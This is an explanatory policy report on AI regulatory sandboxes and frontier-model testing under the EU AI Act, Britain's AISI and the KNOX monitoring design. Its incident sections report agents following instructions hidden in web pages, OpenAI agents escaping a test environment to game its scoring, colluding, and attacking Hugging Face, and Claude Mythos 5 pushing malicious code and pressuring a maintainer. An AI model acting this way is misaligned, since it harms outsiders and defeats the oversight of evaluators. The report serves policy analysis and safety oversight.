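The evidence for the four risks is uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. In experiments, AI-generated text could change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, but manipulation with AI was not yet widespread. Bengio and colleagues also judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but their evidence only ran to December 2025. EU Internet Law & Policy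 Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, was warning that the company was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

Bengio and colleagues' full list also includes unreliable output and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust an AI's answers without enough scrutiny. Sandboxes have looked at both, for example in SmartGuideline's test for invented answers and the over-reliance that Newton's Tree found at one hospital. A count based on the full list would make sandboxes look better, but it would hide whether anyone had examined the four risks above.

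### Sorting the 56 projects

The count covers Norway's 16 projects to the end of 2024, the AI Airlock's 11 products, Spain's 12 systems and the 17 applications in Singapore's 2025 pilot. Each project goes into the first of these categories that fits:

1. The underlying model, if someone tried to find out what the model could do beyond what the product needed.
2. The organisation, if the main findings concern how staff worked with the product or how ready the organisation was for it.
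3. The application, if the parties studied how the product performs or behaves.
4. The law, if they mainly worked out what the rules require or how the rules should apply.

| Programme | Law | Application's behaviour | Organisation using it | Capability of the underlying model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 14 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| UK, AI Airlock | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Spain | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Singapore, pilot | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
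| Total | 30 | 24 | 2 | 0 |

Some of these placements are debatable. The Norwegian project classed under application is the heart failure algorithm at Akershus University Hospital, which the authorities examined for bias. The one classed under organisation is NTNU's trial of Copilot, where much depended on the university's files and access rights. Paul and Åm write that all the Norwegian projects focused on legal questions, which would move both into the first column. The lists from Datatilsynet and DataGuidance identify only 15 of the 16 Norwegian projects, so the remaining one was placed using only Paul and Åm's description.

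The other Norwegian projects are easier to classify. Finterai's project, for example, examined who would be legally responsible for personal data when banks train a shared model, and Datatilsynet concluded that the banks would be. Secure Practice wanted to profile employees by the security risk they pose to their employer, to give each of them suitable training. That is the closest any Norwegian project came to examining cyberattacks, but it concerned people who might fall for an attack, not an AI that could carry one out.

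In the Airlock, the four law projects are the ones that consisted only of workshops. The Philips project is the hardest to classify. It examined radiology reports written by a language model, so it tested a model as much as a product, but the aim was to find out whether the reports were good enough to use as test data. The Spanish companies may have measured robustness and bias, which could move all 12 into the second column, but the published results are about the AI Act's requirements. Singapore's 17 can be classified together because the programme tested applications and, in the words of the AI Verify Foundation, "not the underlying foundation models".

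Someone else might sort a dozen or more of these projects differently, but the fourth column would still be empty. NHS England's comparison of two versions of Claude came closest to belonging there, but it covered only how well they summarised hospital notes.

At least 25 of the 56 projects involved generative AI, so the zero isn't due to older technology. These were all 17 projects in Singapore, four in the Airlock, three in Norway, and Airbus's assistant in Spain. Applicants were already interested in generative AI during the Airlock's pilot: it was used in 31% of the 40 applications that the MHRA counted (other accounts give 36).

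Security tests check whether an attacker can trick an AI product. They can easily be mistaken for tests of the frontier risk, which is that the model helps someone attack other people's systems. Longo, Bagni and Seferi (2025), in *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes' ecosystem*, recommend testing compliance with AI and cybersecurity law in the same sandbox, partly because language models are vulnerable to poisoned data and hostile inputs. Such testing would help protect AI products, but it wouldn't show what damage their models could do.

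### Why nobody tested the models

In Norway and Britain, the authority's legal remit largely determines which risks its sandbox examines. Datatilsynet's officials told Paul and Åm that they won't take on issues beyond their mandate, which is privacy and so doesn't cover whether a language model could help someone make a nerve agent. The MHRA also says that products which don't qualify as medical devices are outside its remit. These two authorities ran 27 of the 56 projects.

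Singapore and Spain could both have included models but chose to concentrate on products, so the limits of their remits don't explain the other 29 cases. IMDA was not applying any particular law in Singapore's pilot, and its first generative AI sandbox had already involved model developers. Spain's decree would also have allowed general-purpose models.

A popular explanation for the lack of frontier model testing in sandboxes is that the AI Act's definition of a sandbox covers only AI systems, which is correct about the law. The safety chapter of the code of practice, by contrast, applies to developers of models and not to AI systems. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which is when a developer would most want to find a dangerous ability.

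But this definition can't have caused the result, because none of the 56 projects took place in an Article 57 sandbox. The definition will matter more for future sandboxes, though it doesn't exclude model developers completely. A developer's own chatbot is an AI system, and Article 57 isn't limited to high-risk systems, so the AI Office's planned sandbox could admit such a chatbot with the developer's model inside it.

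Rules that favour small firms are a weaker explanation. The AI Act gives small companies priority, and so will the AI Office's sandbox. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, so few small companies can do it. But all four programmes admitted large organisations, including Philips, Airbus and Standard Chartered, and Norway's selection tended to favour large public bodies. Norway's requirement that applicants have an establishment in the country was probably a bigger obstacle to foreign model developers than their size.

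Frontier developers may also see little reason to apply, since none of these programmes does much to help them find out whether a new model can design a pathogen.

### Renting a model without seeing inside it

The last explanation is that participants usually rent a model they cannot inspect. Changi General Hospital, for example, could check Claude's answers but couldn't remove Anthropic's safety training.

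This limits what a test can find. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the refusal shows that its safeguards worked on that request, but not whether the model has the knowledge. If it does, someone might still get the instructions by rephrasing the request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps.

For this reason, Samwald and colleagues want evaluators to have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, its internal workings. Evaluators should be at least as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse them. They also need expertise in the particular risk and at least 20 working days for most evaluations. By comparison, many projects in Singapore's pilot took 50 to 100 hours of work in total.

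Companies that build on a model should at least get documentation from its developer, under the commitments listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The AI Office can also request documentation for a national authority when this is strictly necessary, particularly to check a high-risk system built on another company's model. A sandbox authority might therefore learn more about the model than the participant can, but reading documentation does not replace testing the model.

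Lack of access would have made a test poor, but it does less to explain why nobody tried one. A participant could have put dangerous questions to its rented model through the ordinary interface and found at least the most obvious failures. The simpler reason is that sandbox projects start from a product. A hospital needs to know whether its software counts polyps correctly. It has no use for a report on whether the same model could attack a power station, and it would have to pay experts to produce one.

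### Problems that begin in the model

Sandboxes have nevertheless found faults that probably come from the model and could reappear in other products that use it. The MHRA concluded from its work with language models that a product's behaviour can shift significantly "through model behaviour alone", and that without restraints this can take the product beyond its intended purpose. The invented details in TORTUS's notes are one example.

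Updates can cause problems too. NHS England had planned its change of model, so it could compare the old and new versions on the same notes. This would be much harder for a hospital whose supplier changed the model without telling it, because staff might notice only that the summaries seemed different.

In Singapore's trial with Google, which is not among the 56 projects, agents sometimes followed instructions hidden in web pages. Of all the sandbox findings, this comes closest to one of the four risks, loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct a model, which is briefly true for a user whose agent obeys an advertisement. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that nobody controls the system and that there is no clear way to regain control. A hijacked agent would not normally meet it, because the attacker is in control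 and the user can still switch the agent off.

The trial found a weakness that could contribute to a more serious loss of control, but it did not test whether an agent would resist shutdown or try to escape supervision.

### What a model developer can learn from an application

The code gives developers good reason to be interested in such findings. Sandboxes have measured invented information, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance, which the code lists among the possible sources of large-scale risk. Under the code, developers should also evaluate a model with the kinds of tools and software it will work with in real products, if they know what those are. They can learn from a detailed sandbox report which documents the model searches, what actions it can take and how closely people check its work.

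Testing in real use matters because tests before release are an imperfect guide to how a model will behave afterwards. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap and report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. TORTUS AI's test on actual consultations probably gave the model few clues that it was being tested. Such tests could show a developer whether a fault it thought it had fixed in the laboratory still occurs in real use.

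The developer would first have to show that the fault was in the model and not elsewhere in the product. A filter can also hide a model's mistakes, as TORTUS's did for many of the invented passages. NHS England's method of swapping the model while keeping everything else the same isolates the model's contribution. Comparing several products would also help. If five note-taking tools from different companies used the same model and all invented the same kind of medical advice, the model would be the likely cause.

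Even very good results from testing an application are almost no evidence about whether the underlying model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. If a hospital's health chatbot never explains how to make a toxin, it may lack the knowledge, it may be refusing to share it, or nobody may have asked. An attacker would also have little reason to use the chatbot when the model behind it is available directly. Some models are available for anyone to download, and Bengio and colleagues note that their safeguards are easier to remove and that developers can't recall them after release. A filter in the hospital's software doesn't affect those downloaded copies.

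A falling error rate in a sandbox suggests that a model is becoming more reliable, but it should not reassure anyone about misuse, which could become more dangerous as the model improves. A model that makes fewer mistakes with laboratory reports is safer for patients, but the same improvement might make it more useful to someone trying to build a biological weapon. The code recognises that large-scale risks can grow with a model's capabilities.

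### Getting the findings to the developer

In the agent trial, Google helped run the tests and write the report, so it learned about the failures directly. This was unusual, since results from Singapore's pilot and exit reports from AI Act sandboxes can stay confidential.

The AI Act requires authorities to report what they learned from their sandboxes and, where relevant, recommend changes to the Act. It has no equivalent requirement to tell the company that made the model. Developers who sign the code commit to monitoring their models after release and reporting serious incidents, but they may never learn that a hospital found summaries got slightly worse after an update.

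Authorities could close this gap with little effort. The sandbox plan could include the participant's permission to tell the model's developer about any fault that seems to come from the model, without revealing trade secrets or patients' data. The authority would also need to record the exact model version and settings, because the developer may otherwise be unable to reproduce the fault.

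## Could a sandbox be built to test frontier models?

Governments already test frontier models for dangerous abilities, but they do it outside sandboxes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models that developers agree to share, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand access to models. A frontier sandbox would be worth building only if it added to this work without releasing a dangerous model.

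### Testing by invitation

AISI opened in November 2023 and is part of Britain's science and technology department. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests and attracting top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But no law requires companies to give AISI access to their models, so it depends on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests.

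That goodwill seemed less certain in September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that both companies might keep new models from AISI, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. On 2 December, AISI was still reporting results from pre-release testing, and it warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening.

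The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also began with voluntary access. Then called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test major new models before and after release.

In one recent evaluation, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which stay under the developer's control. It measured the gap by how much earlier a closed model with similar abilities had come out. The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

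If that pattern holds, a dangerous hacking ability in a new closed model could be available to anyone about half a year later, and no developer could withdraw it. Early testing would give defenders those months to prepare.

### The AI Office can demand access

The AI Office has the legal power that AISI lacks. *Article 92*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets the Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer complies with the AI Act, if the developer's documents aren't enough to tell. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate large-scale risks. It must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board first, and it may begin with a "structured dialogue" about the developer's own tests and safeguards.

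Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer can't impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation. It may also have to switch off logs of what the evaluators did, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its next model to pass them.

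Model developers that refuse access can be fined up to 3% of yearly sales. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the developer appears to have broken the Act. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that officials could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The AI Office has started with its milder powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It also appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing and opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. A sandbox participant could use this channel to report a fault in a model it had built on, which partly closes the gap between sandboxes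 and model developers.

Staffing may hold the AI Office back more than the law does. The responsible unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

### How a sandbox compares

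| | AISI | AI Office's model evaluations | AI Act sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Whatever the developer agrees to | Can include weights and source code, on demand | The product, under an agreed plan |
| Secrecy | Terms agreed with the developer | Legal duties on officials and outside experts | Legal duties on officials, plus terms in the sandbox plan |
| Expertise | Specialists in testing frontier models | A small unit plus outside experts | Varies, often stronger on law than on testing |
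| Legal consequence | None directly | Fines, restrictions or recall | No fines under the Act, if the participant meets the conditions |
| Publication | Publishes research and some findings | Business secrets stay confidential | Exit report only if both sides agree |

A frontier sandbox would need both expertise like AISI's and the AI Office's power to require access. AISI can't require access, the AI Office has few people to make use of it, and an ordinary AI Act sandbox would have neither the expertise nor the power. Specialists in this work are scarce, which is a good reason to build one sandbox for the whole EU instead of 27.

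A frontier sandbox would also have to publish its findings differently. A Norwegian exit report is useful because other organisations can copy its reasoning, but a detailed account of how a model helped plan a cyberattack would also be useful to attackers. The sandbox could publish its methods, pass marks and legal conclusions but withhold the prompts and the model's answers. Outsiders would then have to trust its account of the results, so independent experts should probably see the full record.

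### Two tests that got out of control

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan describes this as an attempt to cheat on the evaluation. The independent evaluator METR investigated in August and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another and about 700 of them joined the attack.

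The other incident happened at AISI in the same month. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that testers had given AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The model's safeguards against hacking were off. In a small number of runs, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and pressured its maintainer. AISI reported no resulting harm.

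AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It then tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. By the start of October it could resume most of its work.

Most sandbox projects in Norway and Spain involved documents and discussion, so a failed project could do little direct damage. A frontier test site has to plan for the risk that a model might attack somebody outside. Besides being a regulatory sandbox, it would have to isolate the model as a software sandbox does.

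Cutting off internet access makes a test safer but less realistic. Testers can build a replica of the internet instead, but a model may behave better if it recognises the replica. When AISI later replayed its incident, newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

A test site can't rely on the model's own judgement either, so its controls have to work from outside the model. In the replay, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked, even though it often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Somebody needs to watch each run live and be able to stop it. In light of the Hugging Face attack, a site should also check whether agents that should be separate are communicating.

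Testing a frontier model well is also risky, because evaluators need a version with few safeguards, which is the version that would do the most damage if it got out. OpenAI and AISI know more about these tests than almost anyone, and both lost control of one. A national authority with a handful of AI specialists probably shouldn't attempt them.

Outsiders need protection too. Hugging Face, for example, never agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation. Participants in an AI Act sandbox remain liable for damage, but a lawsuit comes long after the attack. A sandbox for frontier models should have a procedure for warning outsiders immediately. It could also require financial guarantees before the test, as the UAE's RegLab can for risky projects.

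### The EU-level sandbox

The AI Office may set up a sandbox of its own under the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act. The text adopted by the European Parliament and Council covers two groups of AI systems:

- systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company that made the model, or by another company in its group
- systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine

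ChatGPT belongs to the first group because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. Exceptions to that group include medical devices and other regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. A start-up that builds hiring software on another company's model would normally have to use a national sandbox.

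Few smaller companies make their own models, so giving them priority is poorly suited to the first group. If the AI Office wants frontier developers to take part, it may need to reserve places for them.

Article 57 doesn't oblige the AI Office to open an EU-level sandbox and sets no date for one, whereas member states have a deadline for theirs.

The sandbox would test the model only through the product, whose filters might hide what the model can do. In the recitals, supervising models is a separate Commission power. But the AI Office holds both powers, so unlike any national authority, it could follow up a worrying sandbox result by evaluating the model itself once the model is on the market.

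The law is less clear before launch. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes unreleased research models. On a strict reading, a chatbot that runs on an unreleased model is therefore not "based on" a general-purpose model and would fall outside the EU-level sandbox. Lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended this. Sandboxes are meant for products that are not yet on sale, and the Commission's draft rules admitted only those, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).

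Article 57 protects sandbox participants from fines under the Act. It doesn't limit this protection to the duties that apply to AI systems, so a developer might argue that it also covers the developer's duties for the model. The AI Office should settle this before it admits a frontier developer, or it could weaken its best means of enforcement.

### A design that hides the model from the regulator

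Few proposals for a frontier-model sandbox have been published, and the closest one is an engineering design. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, try to resolve a conflict between regulators, who want proof of what a model did, and developers, who don't want to hand over its weights.

KNOX runs an AI agent inside a trusted execution environment, which is computer hardware that keeps code and data hidden even from whoever operates the machine. The hardware can also sign a statement of what ran inside it. The process has three steps:

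1. Software turns the user's request into a list of the steps it expects, the tools and system functions the agent may use, and the laws that apply.
2. A monitor compares each action with this list before the agent carries it out, and blocks anything the list doesn't allow.
3. The system keeps a tamper-resistant record of every action and decision, which regulators in several countries can check without seeing the weights.

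Producing this evidence added less than 1% to the computing work in the researchers' tests. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on approval rules for frontier AI, warns that a company might deploy a different model from the one regulators approved. KNOX could also help with this problem, because its record includes a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. An inspector could use the fingerprint to check that the deployed model is the one that passed the test, provided the company ran both the test and the deployed model on this kind of hardware.

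KNOX is much less suited to finding dangerous abilities. It checks whether an agent stays within its permissions, and the laws it covers are the GDPR and HIPAA, a US health privacy law. Its designers assume that attacks come from outside, for example from hostile text on a web page, and that the agent runs on open-weight models from trusted sources. The monitor might have blocked some of what OpenAI's agents did, but its designers don't consider a capable model that tries to defeat it.

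Keeping the weights secret would also rule out some of the deepest tests that the Commission's rules allow. Hardware like this might therefore work best for routine checks after a model's release, with a small group of evaluators getting fuller access before it.

The AI Act requires countries to provide regulatory sandboxes but lets companies choose whether to use them, although Duddu and colleagues write that regulations require companies to run their models in one. Voluntary participation is the main weakness of the idea.

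### What a frontier sandbox could add

Supporters of sandboxes have mostly written about AI in general, but some of their arguments apply well to frontier models. One is that a sandbox could let officials see a model earlier. The AI Office's power to demand access may not cover a model that is still in research, but a developer could bring one to a sandbox months before release, when changing it is easier. AISI already offers expert testing at this stage. In a sandbox run by the AI Office, a developer could also learn from the enforcer what the law requires, which might persuade one that has grown reluctant to share.

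Shared learning is another possible benefit. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) presents the view that sandboxes work best where the law is uncertain and the potential for innovation is high, because live tests then reveal things that consultations can't. Frontier models fit that description. For example, it isn't settled how well a developer must contain a model during a hacking test. Each developer sees mainly its own failures, but an authority that worked with several developers could compare their failures and tell them all which precautions hadn't worked.

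A sandbox could also try out rules before they become law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* argues that supervised experiments can make regulation more adaptive. Suppose lawmakers wanted to require live monitoring of every test for dangerous abilities. Three developers could try the rule for six months while the authority planted harmless breaches and counted how many the monitors caught. Lawmakers would then know roughly what the rule cost and whether it worked.

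Survey evidence adds little to this case. The Cato Institute's *AI sandbox* cites a 2020 World Bank analysis in which 88% of regulators reported that sandboxes had attracted new innovators to their markets, and 55% reported that they had helped lower barriers to entry. Regulators have an interest in reporting success, and attracting more companies isn't the aim of a sandbox for products that could help someone build a weapon.

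### Why not make testing compulsory?

Critics can reply that the developers who most need testing are the least likely to volunteer. AISI's trouble with OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that even companies that have cooperated before may stop. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes instead that regulators could eventually decide whether a high-risk model may be released. Companies would first have to share their own safety tests, and independent bodies such as AISI would gradually take over the testing. If the results weren't good enough, regulators could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

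*Certified Safe* also describes approval as a particularly promising way to regulate frontier AI. Approval's great advantage over a sandbox is that a developer can't avoid an unfavourable result by declining to take part.

Defenders of a sandbox can reasonably answer that a legal duty to pass a test is only as good as the test. According to the release-gate proposal, institutes and standards bodies are still working out the technical details. A sandbox would let regulators develop the tests with willing companies before imposing them on everyone. However, AISI can already do much of this without a sandbox, so defenders would need to show that formal participation produces better tests.

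The two sides also disagree about whether to reward companies for taking part by protecting them from fines. This may be fair for a company testing hiring software, because a mistake affects a limited number of applicants and the authority can stop the trial. A frontier model could harm people anywhere, including people who have never heard of the test. The threat of a large fine is also one of the few ways a regulator can influence a very rich company.

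Sandboxes can attract participants without exempting them from the law, as the AI Airlock and the sandboxes in Norway and Singapore did. But many of those participants wanted expertise they lacked, whereas a frontier developer may know more about its model than any regulator. Developers may therefore need some reward for taking part, and a narrow one would be easier to defend. The authority could promise not to fine developers for failures they report immediately and help investigate, while keeping full penalties for concealment.

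A harder problem for both sides is that a model can cause harm before anyone plans to release it. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face happened during testing. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic has disclosed that Claude reached the internet during the company's own tests and attacked three organisations. A sandbox that admits only nearly finished products would miss such incidents, as would a test required only before release.

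The AI Act may have the same gap. Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations into both companies, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Act exempts research, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. If it does, developers would have more reason to volunteer unfinished models for a frontier sandbox, because the law would already apply to them.

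The release-gate proposal deals with part of the problem by allowing evaluations during and after training. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a company could still use a model internally without telling the regulator. A sandbox could also take models in training, but the developer would choose which models to bring and when, so it could withhold an alarming one.

The AI Office could combine the two approaches for models on the European market by inviting developers to a voluntary programme while keeping its power to demand access from any that refused or withdrew. AISI has no such power. To catch incidents like those of July, though, the AI Office would also need a clear legal right to examine models still in research, and enough specialists to do so.
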